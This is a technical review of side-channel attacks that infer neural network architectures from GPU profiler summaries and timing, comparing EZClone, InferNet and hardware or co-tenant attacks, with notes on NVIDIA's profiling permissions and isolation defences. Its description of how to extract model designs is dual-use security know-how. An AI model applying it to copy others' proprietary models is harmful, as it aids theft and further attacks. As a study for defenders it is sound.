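# Inferring neural network architectures from aggregate GPU profiles and system metrics

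## Neural network architectures, GPU kernels and profilers

Programmers use profilers to find out why their code is slow. When a neural network runs on a graphics processor (GPU), a profiler can print a short summary of which functions ran there, how many times, and for how long. This summary can be enough to identify the network's design, even though it contains no source code and none of the numbers the network learned in training. Security researchers call this kind of leak a side channel, meaning an observable by-product of a computation that reveals something its owner did not mean to disclose. In *EZClone*, O'Brien Weiss, Alves and Kundu (2023) trained classifiers that take such a summary and return the name of a network design. In *InferNet*, Anwar, O'Brien Weiss and colleagues (2026) extended the attack to language models and to a second software framework.

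### Layers, architectures and variants

A deep neural network consists of layers. Each layer takes an array of numbers, does a fixed kind of arithmetic on it and passes the result on. In a convolutional layer, the main kind used in image recognition, small grids of numbers called filters slide over the image, and each filter produces a map of where its pattern occurs. A fully connected layer multiplies its whole input by one matrix. Matrix multiplications also take up most of the running time of transformers, the networks behind current language models. Other layers between these need much less computation. For example, batch normalisation rescales the numbers, and ReLU sets the negative ones to zero.

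The architecture is the types, sizes and connections of the layers. The weights are the numbers in the filters and matrices, learned during training. O'Brien Weiss and colleagues write *f* for the architecture, θ for the weights and *f*^θ for the working model. Two companies can train the same *f* on different data and get different θ. The GPU then does the same multiplications for both models with different numbers, so a record of its work gives information about *f* but very little about θ.

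Architectures come in families, and the members of a family are its variants. The family that turns up most often in this literature is ResNet, which He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, built from repeated blocks. Each block is two or three convolutions with a shortcut that carries the block's input around them and adds it to their output. After an opening 7×7 convolution the blocks come in four stages, and a variant is little more than a choice of block and of how often to repeat it:

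| Variant | Convolutions in a block | Blocks per stage | Multiply-adds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 3×3, 3×3 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 1.8 billion |
| ResNet34 | 3×3, 3×3 | 3, 4, 6, 3 | 3.6 billion |
| ResNet50 | 1×1, 3×3, 1×1 | 3, 4, 6, 3 | 3.8 billion |
| ResNet101 | 1×1, 3×3, 1×1 | 3, 4, 23, 3 | 7.6 billion |

ResNet34 and ResNet50 have the same number of blocks and do almost the same amount of arithmetic, so they would be hard to tell apart from total load alone. They differ in the kind of convolution they use. ResNet50 and ResNet101, by contrast, use the same kinds of layer but repeat them a different number of times.

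Both differences appear in a profile. Raikundalia (2021), in *PyTorch Profiler*, ran ResNet18 under the profiler built into the PyTorch framework and counted 20 convolutions. Wilson (2024), in *Debugging and Optimization of PyTorch Models*, did the same with ResNet50 and counted 53. These counts are higher than the numbers in the networks' names because a shortcut needs a 1×1 convolution wherever the sizes at its two ends differ. ResNet18 has 1 opening convolution, 16 in its blocks and 3 on shortcuts, while ResNet50 has 1 opening convolution, 48 in its blocks and 4 on shortcuts.

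### From a layer to a GPU kernel

A GPU kernel is a function that many GPU threads execute in parallel, such as a matrix multiplication routine. (Operating system kernels and convolution filters, which some authors also call kernels, are unrelated.) Programmers who build networks rarely write kernels. They request a convolutional layer through PyTorch, for example, and the request passes through several pieces of software before it reaches the GPU.

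Wilson's profile of ResNet50 on an NVIDIA A100 shows the upper part of a convolution's path to the GPU. The request enters PyTorch as the operator `aten::conv2d`, passes through two general wrappers, and reaches `aten::cudnn_convolution`. This operator calls cuDNN, NVIDIA's library of neural-network routines, which selects a kernel and launches it. Fully connected layers instead use cuBLAS, a library for matrix arithmetic. Both libraries are part of CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for running general programs on its GPUs. A profile that O'Brien Weiss and colleagues took on a Quadro RTX 8000 shows the bottom of the path, where a convolution appears under a kernel name that begins with `cudnn::detail::implicit_convolve`.

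PyTorch can also run convolutions without cuDNN. In Raikundalia's GPU run of ResNet18, it used its own code, and the profile lists `im2col_kernel`, which rearranges the image into a matrix, followed by `sgemm_32x32x32_NN`, a single-precision matrix multiplication. The kernel names therefore depend on the software as well as on the layer.

They depend on the layer because no single method of convolution is fast for every shape. Chetlur, Woolley and colleagues (2014), in *cuDNN*, the paper that introduced the library, count eleven numbers that define a convolution: how many images arrive at once (N), how many channels each has (C), their height and width, the number of filters (K), the filters' height and width (R and S), two strides (how far the filter jumps between positions) and two paddings. The output for image *n* and filter *k* at position (*p*, *q*) is

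O[n, k, p, q] = Σ F[k, c, r, s] · D[n, c, p′, q′], summed over c, r and s,

where F holds the filters, D the input, and (*p*′, *q*′) is the input point under cell (*r*, *s*) of the filter. Written as a program this is seven nested loops, and there are many ways to arrange them.

One way to compute a convolution is to turn it into a matrix multiplication. The filters become a matrix with K rows and C·R·S columns. The input becomes a matrix with C·R·S rows and one column for every output position in every image, which means copying each input value up to R·S times. Raikundalia's ResNet18 run, for example, processed five images at once. An early layer has 64 channels of 56×56 points and 64 filters of 3×3, so the GPU multiplies a 64×576 matrix by a 576×15,680 one. A layer near the end has 512 channels of 7×7 points and 512 filters of the same size, so the GPU multiplies a 512×4,608 matrix by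 a 4,608×245 one. Both products take exactly 578,027,520 multiply-adds, because He and colleagues doubled the number of filters whenever they halved the image's height and width, to keep the amount of computation per layer constant.

The two are still very different jobs for a GPU. Matrix routines work on tiles of fixed size, which they load into fast on-chip memory. With 64×64 tiles, the early layer's output breaks into 245 tiles and the late layer's into only 32, which is too few to occupy a large GPU. A library can use another tile size, or it can split the late layer's inner sum of 4,608 terms into pieces, compute them in parallel and add the results. The profiles that Anwar and colleagues collected contain a kernel called `splitKreduce`, which, judging by its name, does that final addition.

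Other methods suit other shapes. Chetlur and colleagues describe the fast Fourier transform (FFT), which can save a great deal of arithmetic but needs the filters padded to the size of the image. This padding is wasteful when filters are small, and the method is inefficient with strides above one. They also describe direct convolution, which uses code written by hand for particular ranges of the eleven numbers. One such library performed well on large batches but poorly on batches of 64 images or fewer. The 2014 version of cuDNN used a single matrix-based routine for everything, but later versions use several methods. The profiles of Anwar and colleagues include FFT kernels and Winograd kernels (a method that saves multiplications on small filters) as well as matrix ones.

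On a given system, each combination of layer type and size maps to a specific kernel, as Anwar and colleagues say, but many layers share the same kernel. When O'Brien Weiss and colleagues profiled ten runs of GoogLeNet, an image network with dozens of convolutions of various sizes, a single convolution kernel accounted for 370 launches, or 37 per image. The complete profile contained only about fifteen different GPU kernels. A kernel's name therefore narrows down the possible layers without identifying the exact one, which has to be inferred from launch counts and times.

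### The same run as a trace and as a summary

A profiler can keep what it observes in two forms. Take one ResNet block of the simpler type and suppose that each step launches one kernel. With round timings invented for the purpose, a time-series trace, which records events in order, would look like this:

| Start (µs) | Kernel | Duration (µs) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | convolution | 40 |
| 42 | batch normalisation | 6 |
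| 50 | ReLU | 3 |
| 55 | convolution | 44 |
| 101 | batch normalisation | 6 |
| 109 | addition | 4 |
| 115 | ReLU | 3 |

An aggregate profile of the same 118 microseconds has one line per kernel:

| Kernel | Calls | Total (µs) | Average (µs) | Minimum (µs) | Maximum (µs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| convolution | 2 | 84 | 42 | 40 | 44 |
| batch normalisation | 2 | 12 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| ReLU | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
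| addition | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The summary omits the order of kernel launches, so it doesn't show that the addition comes after the second convolution, which is the evidence for the shortcut. It also omits the start times and the idle gaps between launches. If a kernel is called twice, the minimum and maximum give both durations, but with three or more calls they no longer give every duration. In a sample from NVIDIA's post introducing its profiler nvprof, one line covers 1,000 launches of a kernel that took between 425 microseconds and 1.14 milliseconds, without showing which launches were slow. A full trace in the same post also lists the grid of threads for each launch, a further hint at layer size that is missing from the summary.

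nvprof is the tool behind both EZClone and InferNet. The two papers speak of its "aggregate mode", and the output they describe is what NVIDIA's *Profiler User's Guide* calls summary mode, the default. (The guide reserves "aggregate mode" for a different setting, which can confuse anyone who reads the papers next to the manual.) On request nvprof also samples system metrics, meaning readings for the device as a whole such as clock speed, power and temperature, and reports their average, minimum and maximum. The tool is an old one by now: PyTorch's current documentation sends people who want kernel-level detail to newer profilers such as NVIDIA's Nsight Compute.

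Anwar and colleagues argue that an attacker may have reason to prefer aggregate profiles to traces. A GPU can schedule its work differently on each run, it slows down when it gets hot, and its kernels compete for shared resources, so the fine detail of a trace varies between runs while sums and averages remain stable. The argument is plausible, but they experimented only with aggregate profiles and did not measure how a classifier trained on traces would have done on the same networks.

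### Three things an attacker may want

Model extraction means copying a model that the attacker is not supposed to have, and these attacks differ considerably in what they recover.

One way to infer a victim's architecture is to choose it from a list of known architectures, called the candidate set. The attacker profiles every architecture in the set and trains a classifier on the results. The classifier then predicts one architecture from the set based on the victim's profile. EZClone and InferNet both work this way, InferNet with 90 candidates. Researchers measure top-1 accuracy, which is how often the classifier's first choice is right, or top-5 accuracy, which is how often the right answer is among its first five choices. A correct prediction identifies the architecture exactly, but if the victim's architecture is not in the set, every possible prediction is wrong. Closed-world tests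 cannot detect this failure because they only use victims from the candidate set.

An attacker can reconstruct a network layer by layer, first predicting the sequence of layers and then filling in their sizes and connections. DeepSniffer, an attack that Anwar and colleagues review, does this from the volume of memory traffic on a hardware bus. Reconstruction can recover an unpublished design if it uses familiar types of layers. According to O'Brien Weiss and colleagues, the method works poorly on unusual layers and connections and does not recover the architecture exactly. It also needs the order of events, which an aggregate profile lacks.

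Recovering a network's weights usually takes a different kind of signal. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025) describes one attack, BarraCUDA, that recovered the weights of convolutional layers from the electromagnetic emissions of NVIDIA GPUs.

The usual reason given for hiding an architecture is that models are commercial property. Mohammadi and colleagues point to the engineering, data and training behind them, and cite an estimate of more than $100 million for training models like GPT-3 and GPT-4. But most of that money goes toward training the weights, and some architectures, such as ResNet50, have been public for years (since 2015 in its case). The property argument is strongest for a company that designed its own architecture, but a candidate set of public networks doesn't include unpublished designs.

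The better reason to infer an architecture is that it enables other attacks. O'Brien Weiss and colleagues note that methods for recovering weights typically assume the attacker already knows the architecture. It also helps an attacker with black-box access, who can only send inputs and read outputs. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how such an attacker can train a substitute model to imitate the target's answers, and can give it the same layers if the architecture is known. Because the attacker can see everything inside the substitute, they can use it to craft adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that make a model misclassify them.

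Anwar and colleagues add that many developers no longer train models from scratch but fine-tune a public model, training it a little further on their own data. Knowing the architecture's name may then lead directly to a public set of weights close to the victim's own. Their experiments only identify the architecture and do not measure how close those weights are.

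## Who can read a GPU profile, and how access is restricted

An aggregate profile is only useful to an attacker who can obtain one. Someone with a copy of the program on their own computer can run any profiler they like, while a customer who sends images to a web service can't run one at all. Several positions lie between these two:

| Observer | What they can see | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
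| Holder of the executable, on their own machine | Kernel names, call counts and times, hardware counters, system metrics | Very little, since they administer the machine |
| Ordinary app on an edge device, such as a robot's onboard computer | Whole-device readings | Profilers need root, the highest level of access |
| Someone logged in to a server under the account that runs the model | Kernel names, counts and times for programs they start, plus system metrics | Hardware counters usually need administrator rights |
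| Another tenant on the same GPU | Delays in their own programs, plus readings such as total GPU load | They cannot start the victim's program under a profiler |
| Customer of a query-only API | Answers, and how long they take | No access to the machine |

An attack that uses aggregate GPU profiles doesn't work against a model that its owner runs on private hardware and offers only through an API, because the inputs and answers that customers see contain no kernel names. Customers can time the replies, but a reply time includes network delay and queueing as well as GPU work, and it is a single number, whereas a profile contains hundreds.

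### Attackers who hold the program

EZClone and InferNet both assume a much stronger attacker, who has the victim's model as an executable file and runs it on a GPU with nvprof switched on. Both papers call this black-box access because the attacker can't see the architecture or weights inside the file. The term usually describes access through an API, so readers may think these attacks need far less access than they do.

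The two papers disagree about what rights the attacker needs on the machine. In 2023 O'Brien Weiss and colleagues wrote that the biggest drawback of nvprof is that it requires administrator rights, but they gave three reasons why this requirement might not stop an attack. When a company licenses its model as an executable, the customer is the administrator of the machine that runs it. The administrator of an edge device may be malicious. Some systems may have the requirement turned off.

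Anwar and colleagues instead assume an attacker without root access. They argue that cloud platforms run different versions of CUDA and don't all enforce NVIDIA's restriction, and that old CUDA tools may still work inside containers (packaged environments in which cloud customers often run software). They say InferNet applies where a platform leaves aggregate profiling open to the attacker, and they don't claim that every machine-learning cloud service does.

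The 2023 argument is sound for software that a vendor ships to customers, but it doesn't cover a model on a server that the attacker doesn't control. The 2026 argument would extend the attack to such servers, but the main experiment doesn't test this, because no user in it profiles a program that another user started. Anwar and colleagues profiled all 90 candidates themselves, on Google Colaboratory and on a local server, and set aside a quarter of the profiles to stand in for the victim's.

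Anyone who holds the executable may also have easier ways to learn the architecture. Reverse engineers can take a program apart with tools such as Ghidra and IDA Pro, and Anwar and colleagues cite several papers that recover architectures from compiled models. They answer that these methods need a stronger attacker, who has access to the file system, skill in reverse engineering or the means to instrument a running program. They are right about skill, since it takes much less of it to run a profiler. The point about file access is weak, because InferNet's attacker has the victim's executable too. (A system can let someone run a file without letting them read it, but the threat model doesn't mention such an arrangement.)

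O'Brien Weiss and colleagues also describe an easier route. Many programs load PyTorch from a separate library when they start. An attacker can replace that library with a version that does the same work but has PyTorch's built-in profiler turned on. The profiler records a detailed trace of every operation, and their proposed parser turns the trace into PyTorch code for the same architecture. The method does not rely on a set of candidate architectures, so it could also recover an unpublished design.

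Developers can make these routes harder by obfuscating the code, which hinders disassembly, or by building PyTorch into the program, which leaves no separate library to replace. nvprof still works in both cases because it records CUDA activity whether the program is shipped as source code or as a binary. Encrypting the model file doesn't hide the kernels either, because the program must decrypt the model before the GPU can run it. These are the strongest reasons to use the aggregate profile against shipped software. But an administrator could in principle also read the decrypted model from memory, which would give them the weights as well as the architecture.

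For an attacker who has the executable, the profile mainly saves time and effort. EZClone takes less than a minute per architecture, according to O'Brien Weiss and colleagues, and requires no knowledge of the program's internals. For a vendor who ships executables, the kernel summary is one of several ways the architecture can leak, so blocking access to it would not by itself keep the architecture secret.

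### Kernel tracing and hardware counters

Whether the attack works for someone who isn't an administrator depends on NVIDIA's rules for profilers, which go back to a 2018 paper by Naghibijouybari and colleagues, *Rendered Insecure*. According to *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH*, by Kim, Lim and colleagues, the 2018 attack ran a spy program on the same GPU as its victim. The program used CUPTI, the NVIDIA library that supplies profilers with data, to read performance counters, which are hardware totals of events such as memory accesses. The victim's activity changed the readings, and from the changes the researchers recovered keystrokes, recognised websites and inferred the number of neurons in a benchmark network. O'Brien Weiss and colleagues point out that a neuron count is far from a full description of an architecture.

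NVIDIA responded by changing its drivers so that regular users could not read the counters unless an administrator allowed it. According to NVIDIA's permissions page, the change took effect in driver version 418.43 on Linux and 419.17 on Windows.

At first the restriction blocked tracing as well as profiling. Tracing records which kernels and memory copies ran and when. Profiling, in NVIDIA's narrower sense, reads the hardware counters, which measure such things as use of the GPU's cache or its matrix units. Larkin (2018), in *NVIDIA Profiling Tools*, lists both of these metrics for nvprof. With the CUDA 10.1 toolkit, a regular user under the restriction could neither trace nor profile, according to NVIDIA's page on CUPTI's permission errors. With CUDA 10.2, the same user can trace normally but still cannot read the counters. A page for the Visual Profiler, NVIDIA's graphical tool, gives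 the same two rules. *Limitations*, NVIDIA's list of known issues in CUPTI, adds that this change applies to desktop platforms.

Kernel names, call counts and durations are all tracing data under NVIDIA's definitions, so a regular user on a desktop platform has been able to collect most of an aggregate profile since CUDA 10.2, even with the restriction on. O'Brien Weiss and colleagues wrote that nvprof needs administrator rights, without distinguishing tracing from other profiling, and Anwar and colleagues wrote that a platform either restricts access or leaves it open. If tracing works as documented, the 2023 paper overstates the obstacle, and the attacker in the 2026 paper only needs to be able to run the victim's program, even if the cloud provider has restricted access.

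If a security check finds the restriction turned on, it protects the server's counters but probably not its kernel names. An operator can test this by running a profiler on a harmless test program from an account without administrator rights.

At least some cloud providers leave NVIDIA's restriction on performance counters in place, but their customers may still be able to trace their kernels. In *How-To Enable NVIDIA GPU Performance Counters for Non-Admin Users*, a help page that the provider Crusoe updated in March 2026, Kambli confirms that NVIDIA's drivers reserve counters for administrators by default and explains how to lift the restriction. In *Enable NVIDIA Nsight Compute Profiling for Your Customers*, a developer's note, msaroufim urges companies that rent out GPUs to lift it for everyone, and they have a commercial reason to do so. Both documents are about Nsight Compute, a profiler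 that depends on counters. NVIDIA's page for that tool shows that regular users get only an error message under the restriction, but this error doesn't establish that kernel tracing is also blocked.

### Whose programs a profiler can trace

NVIDIA's permission pages describe no way for a regular user to trace a program that somebody else has started. In their tables, permission depends on the rights of the user who runs the target program, and the suggested remedies are to start that program with more rights or to relax the setting for everyone. Another tenant on the GPU therefore has no documented way to get the victim's kernel names, even on a machine where tracing is open to all users.

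Someone logged in under the account that runs the model has better access, because they can start a second copy of it under a profiler. But they can usually also open the model's files, which normally contain the architecture. They would need the profile only if those files were encrypted or obfuscated, as in shipped software.

The rules are stricter on edge devices, such as those built on Tegra, NVIDIA's line of chips for robots, vehicles and similar machines. According to NVIDIA's permissions page, profiling on Tegra requires root, and an administrator must also enable profiler support in the device's configuration and reinstall that configuration. An ordinary app therefore cannot get kernel names, although NVIDIA's tegrastats utility prints whole-device readings without special rights. These restrictions do not stop a malicious administrator, who is the edge attacker O'Brien Weiss and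 colleagues have in mind.

From driver version R610, an administrator can grant three separate capabilities to a single user, a group or everybody. The first allows profiling within a context (roughly one program's own work on the GPU), the second allows profiling of the whole device, and the third allows hardware tracing of the whole device. The two device-wide capabilities need the most caution on a shared machine because they presumably expose the effects of other users' work, as the counters did in 2018. An administrator can't limit a capability to one GPU, but a user who holds it can profile only the GPUs they already have access to. NVIDIA doesn't say on its page whether the ordinary kernel tracing that CUDA 10.2 opened now needs one of these capabilities, which is another reason to test with a regular account.

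The new capabilities currently coexist with an older driver option, `NVreg_RestrictProfilingToAdminUsers`. Setting the option to 0 gives every user full profiling access, regardless of capabilities. Setting it to 1 restricts regular users, but a capability can override the restriction for some of them. The status flag that administrators have used to check the restriction reflects only the old option, so it can show "restricted" on a server where some users have full access. NVIDIA plans to remove the old option in a future release.

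### Containers, virtual machines and old tools

A container uses the driver of the machine that hosts it, so the host's restriction also applies inside the container. According to NVIDIA, to allow profiling in a container, an administrator must either enable access on the host or start the container with SYS_ADMIN, a privilege that covers much more than profiling. Opening the counters to all users on the host also opens them to users of its containers.

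This weakens one of the arguments in the 2026 paper. Anwar and colleagues suggest that old CUDA tools in a container may remain usable where newer profilers enforce restrictions, and they cite an attack called Leaky DNN. But Leaky DNN ran in a virtual machine, which has its own operating system and graphics driver. According to Kim and colleagues, the attackers replaced the driver in their virtual machine with a version from before the restriction, which let them read counters while a victim trained networks in another virtual machine on the same GPU. A tenant who controls the driver can undo a restriction that the driver enforces, but a tenant in an ordinary container doesn't control the driver. Old tools might well trace kernels in a container, but only because NVIDIA reopened tracing to regular users, and only for the tenant's own programs.

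nvprof itself is on its way out. NVIDIA has deprecated it, plans to remove it from CUDA, and names Volta, a GPU generation from 2017, as the last that it fully supports. The Tesla T4 and Quadro RTX 8000, on which both papers ran their experiments, belong to the next generation, Turing. Larkin's slides list tracing support for Turing as new in CUDA 10.0, alongside Nsight Compute as the new kernel profiler. The experiments worked on these cards because tracing is enough for a kernel summary. Anwar and colleagues add that from CUDA 11.1 onward the toolkit moves to Nsight Systems, another of NVIDIA's newer profilers.

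The end of nvprof would not stop the attack, because any tool that traces kernels can count them and add up their times. But the attacker would have to profile every candidate again with the newer tool, on a GPU it supports, and rewrite the code that turns the tool's output into numbers for the classifier. Both papers used profiles collected with nvprof, so their accuracy figures don't directly apply to a server with a recent GPU and toolkit.

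### Attacks that read hardware signals

Earlier attacks on architectures used more detailed signals, and most of them needed a different kind of access. Hermes reads the traffic on PCIe, the connection between a computer's main processor and its GPU. This connection carries all the instructions and data for the GPU, and on the systems that Hermes attacks, they are unencrypted. Anwar and colleagues describe the result as lossless recovery, meaning that the attacker gets the complete model. Hermes requires direct access to the hardware, which a cloud customer doesn't have. O'Brien Weiss and colleagues note that someone with this access could also reconstruct the equivalent of an nvprof profile from the traffic, without administrator rights. NVIDIA's software permissions therefore don't protect against someone who can attach equipment to the machine.

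DeepSniffer, which infers layers from the volume of memory traffic, also needs access to the hardware. Leaky DNN doesn't need that access because it exploits context switching, the change from one program to another on a shared GPU. This switching delays the spy program in ways that depend on the victim. The attackers inferred layers and training settings. Kim and colleagues list three victim networks, all in training at the time: a multilayer perceptron (a plain stack of fully connected layers), ZFNet and VGG16. Training repeats the same computation many times, so a spy program can measure it many times.

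Anwar and colleagues present these attacks as evidence of a trade-off in which more privileged access yields a more complete model, and they place InferNet at the less privileged end. That placement is fair relative to Hermes and DeepSniffer, since InferNet needs no equipment, but less clear relative to Leaky DNN. InferNet's attacker needs no neighbouring victim or old driver, but must have the victim's program and be able to run it, so a tenant without the program could attempt Leaky DNN but not InferNet.

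### What a neighbour can still measure

Even if an operator blocks access to every profiler, other tenants on the GPU can still time their own programs, which run more slowly when another tenant is using the GPU heavily. Two recent attacks rely only on these timings.

Kim and colleagues exploit the fact that a GPU by default runs one program at a time, in turns of at most about two milliseconds on the cards they tested. Their spy program repeatedly launches a kernel that does no useful work and takes slightly longer than one turn, so the GPU has to interrupt it, give the victim a turn and then let the spy finish. The attacker subtracts the time the kernel takes when nothing else is running, which leaves roughly the length of the victim's turn. Many repetitions produce a time-series trace of turn lengths, without any kernel names.

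These sequences differ between networks. VGG13, which has two more layers than VGG11, produced a longer recurring pattern, and adding batch normalisation made the pattern longer still. Kim and colleagues trained a classifier on traces of 20 candidate architectures from the VGG, ResNet and ShuffleNet families and tested it on new traces of the same 20. They report an F1 score, which combines how often the classifier is right when it names a given architecture with how often it recognises that architecture when it is the true one. The score averaged 94.40% over three GPUs, compared with about 5% for guessing. When the victim trained on images that the attacker had never used, the score fell by less than one percentage point, so the classifier had not simply learned the images.

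That average comes from a GPU that only the spy and the victim were using. Kim and colleagues also ran the attack on one card with one to three unrelated programs in the background. F1 averaged 85.87% when the attacker had prepared with the same number of background programs as were running during the attack. It averaged 67.67% when the numbers differed, and fell to 50.16% in the worst case. Overall F1 with background programs was 73.74%. They suggest that an attacker could estimate the background load with tools that any user can run and prepare accordingly, but they did not test this.

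For someone who operates a deployed model, the more important limit is that the victim models were being trained, as in Leaky DNN. A deployed model mostly runs inference, in short bursts as requests come in, and the experiment has no results for inference. The attack also depends on programs taking turns on the GPU. NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS) lets several CUDA programs use the GPU at the same time, and when Kim and colleagues switched it on, they saw no turn-taking between their spy and another CUDA program, so the method would have nothing to measure between two neural networks under MPS.

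*TEXAS*, a master's thesis by Motta, measures competition for parts of the chip. One spy program repeatedly fetches data through the texture units, which GPUs use to read images in graphics. Another repeatedly copies data into the fast on-chip memory through a dedicated path. Both slow down when a neighbouring program heavily uses the same parts of the memory system. The two spy programs run one after the other to avoid interfering with each other, and a classifier then takes both sets of delays as input.

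The thesis covers 30 models and workloads in five categories: convolutional networks, transformers, recurrent networks, diffusion models (which generate images) and cryptocurrency mining. On an RTX 4070, the classifier recognised the category with an F1 of 0.94. On two other cards, with fewer models and without mining, it scored 0.91. Combining two signals, the thesis's main idea, adds little to category recognition, since the texture signal alone reached about 0.93.

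The scores for individual models range from 0.63 to 0.96 and come from separate tests, each with only a few candidate models. The 0.96 is for distinguishing two types of recurrent network, GRU and LSTM. One of the 0.63 scores is for distinguishing Stable Diffusion 1.5 from a smaller version of it, where random guessing would score about 0.5. The other is for distinguishing three DenseNets that differ mainly in depth. None of these scores is comparable with the 94.40% of Kim and colleagues, whose classifier chose among 20 architectures.

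The launch counts in a kernel summary should distinguish DenseNets of different depths. But a spy who measures delays sees only that the neighbour's memory demands are slightly heavier or last slightly longer. Motta also tried to estimate the number of layers in a convolutional network from the delays, and found a real trend with a wide spread.

TEXAS covers inference as well as training, which brings it closer to a deployed service, but its other conditions are demanding. The spy and victim share a GPU on a machine with no container or virtual machine between them. The attacker needs the victim's model of GPU for preparation, because the delays differ between GPU models and Motta had to retrain the classifier for each one. The victim has to run the same workload long enough for both spies to take their measurements. Like EZClone and InferNet, the classifier can identify only workloads the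 attacker prepared for.

Restricting profilers doesn't stop either attack, because both use timing functions that any CUDA program may call. Separating the tenants is more promising. Server GPUs since the Ampere generation offer Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), which divides the chip into partitions with their own processors and memory. Kim and colleagues expect MIG to stop their attack, as long as nobody can start a spy program inside the victim's partition. Motta thinks it would greatly reduce the delays that TEXAS measures, but couldn't check because the consumer cards used in the thesis don't support it. Neither tested an attack across partitions.

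Some evidence suggests that the separation is incomplete. Motta reviews a paper by Zhang and colleagues, who found that MIG partitions still share part of the hardware that translates memory addresses. They used it to send up to 31 kilobits per second from one partition to another. This required cooperating sender and receiver programs, so it doesn't show that a spy could identify an uncooperative neighbour's network. Miao and colleagues came closer to that. According to Motta, they used shared units such as the video encoder and the memory controller to infer things about neighbouring workloads, even with MIG in place. Motta doesn't mention neural network architectures among the things they inferred.

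Operators can also use confidential computing, a mode in which recent NVIDIA GPUs protect a tenant's data from the machine's owner and encrypt it on its way to the GPU. The encryption should defeat Hermes, which needs to read unencrypted traffic. It doesn't change how long kernels take, so an observer who can time them may still learn something. NVIDIA's permissions page has no separate rules for this mode or for MIG, so an operator who relies on either should test what a profiler returns with it enabled.

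## What an aggregate profile records about a network

Running a profiler on a model produces a table of a few dozen lines. EZClone and InferNet collect their profiles in the same way. A program loads a network, runs it on ten all-zero inputs, one at a time, and exits, while nvprof totals the activity it records. Many of these networks have public source code, so anyone can compare the number of layers in the code with the totals in the profile.

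### Kernels, API calls and system readings

An aggregate profile has three groups of entries:

| Group | What one line describes | Figures on the line |
|---|---|---|
| Kernels and memory copies | A function that ran on the GPU, or copying in one direction, such as from main memory to the GPU | Share of GPU time, total time, calls, average, minimum, maximum |
| CUDA API calls | A type of request that the program made to CUDA, such as launching a kernel or reserving memory | Share of API time, total time, calls, average, minimum, maximum |
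| System readings | A sensor: processor clock, memory clock, temperature, power or fan speed | Number of samples, average, minimum, maximum |

The six figures for kernels and API calls are nvprof's standard columns, which also appear in a training example in *NVIDIA Profilers* (2019) from OLCF, a supercomputing centre at Oak Ridge in the United States. Two of the six can be calculated from the others. The average is the total divided by the number of calls, and the share is the total divided by the sum of all totals in the group. Totals and call counts grow with the number of inputs, while averages stay roughly the same.

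The absence of a line from a network's profile is also evidence. O'Brien Weiss and colleagues give the example of a convolution kernel that ResNet18 launches and GoogLeNet never does, so a victim whose profile includes that kernel isn't GoogLeNet.

The API calls partly duplicate the GPU entries, because the program has to request every kernel and every copy. But an API time, according to NVIDIA, is how long the call took on the processor thread that made it, and this can include a lot of waiting. In the GoogLeNet profile that O'Brien Weiss and colleagues took on a Quadro RTX 8000, 364 copy requests took 5,376 milliseconds, one of which took 5,361. The average is 14.8 milliseconds, but it would be about 0.04 without that request. The long request was probably waiting for the GPU to start up, which has little to do with GoogLeNet.

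API call counts can be more informative. Anwar and colleagues profiled GoogLeNet and the language model RoBERTa on a Tesla T4. The call `cudaDeviceGetStreamPriorityRange` occurs 1,141 times in the GoogLeNet profile and once in the RoBERTa profile. GoogLeNet has 57 convolutions and 57 batch normalisations, so ten inferences run these layers 1,140 times. The most likely explanation is that cuDNN makes the call each time it runs one of them. RoBERTa has neither type of layer.

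nvprof samples the system readings at intervals over the whole run. The GPU entries in the Quadro profile of GoogLeNet add up to about 29 milliseconds, but the program spent more than five seconds on one API call alone. The GPU was therefore working for less than 1% of the run, and the average power and temperature mostly describe a GPU that was starting up or waiting. Even the number of samples is informative, since a longer run produces more of them: the T4 profiles contain 26 temperature samples for GoogLeNet and 61 for RoBERTa.

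### Counting GoogLeNet's layers

GoogLeNet consists of a few opening layers followed by nine modules, each of which passes its input through four parallel branches and joins the results. PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.googlenet* defines the version in TorchVision, the library of image networks from which O'Brien Weiss and colleagues took their candidates. In this version, each module has four 1×1 convolutions and two 3×3 convolutions. With the three opening convolutions (7×7, 1×1 and 3×3), the network has 57 convolutions, each followed by batch normalisation. The code also defines two extra classifiers that run only during training.

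The Quadro profile fits these numbers:

| Line in the profile | Calls in 10 inferences | Calls per inference | Layers in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalisation | 570 | 57 | 57 batch normalisations |
| Implicit convolution | 370 | 37 | 37 convolutions of 1×1 |
| Winograd convolution | 190 | 19 | 19 convolutions of 3×3 |

That leaves the 7×7 convolution, whose ten calls presumably belong to one of the lines that O'Brien Weiss and colleagues left out of their partial table.

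This match compares published totals with a count of layers in the code, and the profile does not link individual launches to layers. The batch-normalisation count leaves little doubt. The assignment of the two convolution kernels is an inference, but a natural one, because Winograd's method is meant for small filters larger than 1×1 and the counts agree exactly.

Memory copies provide another check. For each convolution and its batch normalisation, PyTorch stores one array of filters and five arrays for the normalisation, which makes 342 arrays for the 57 pairs. The final fully connected layer adds two arrays, and the ten inputs need a copy each, so there should be 354 copies to the GPU. The T4 profile has 354, while the Quadro profile has 356. The two extra copies could come from a difference in the test program or the software version.

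The profile matches TorchVision's GoogLeNet, which differs slightly from the published design. One branch of each module should contain a 5×5 convolution, but TorchVision uses a 3×3, which is noted as a known bug in a code comment. PyTorch's published code for a later release still has the bug. A faithful GoogLeNet would have ten 3×3 and nine 5×5 convolutions, and cuDNN might well use a different kernel for the larger filters. If a company wrote its own GoogLeNet from the original paper, the network's profile could therefore differ from the one an attacker collects with TorchVision.

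The times in the profile are a poor guide to the amount of arithmetic because they depend on the kernel's efficiency as well as the layer's size. For a standard 224×224 image, the 1×1 convolutions need about 369 million multiply-adds and the 3×3 convolutions about 1,010 million. If the assignment above is right, the 1×1 convolutions took more than twice as long, 12.8 milliseconds against 5.5 over the ten inferences. Winograd's method reduces the number of multiplications, and small 1×1 layers may leave much of a large GPU unused.

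### Counting RoBERTa's layers

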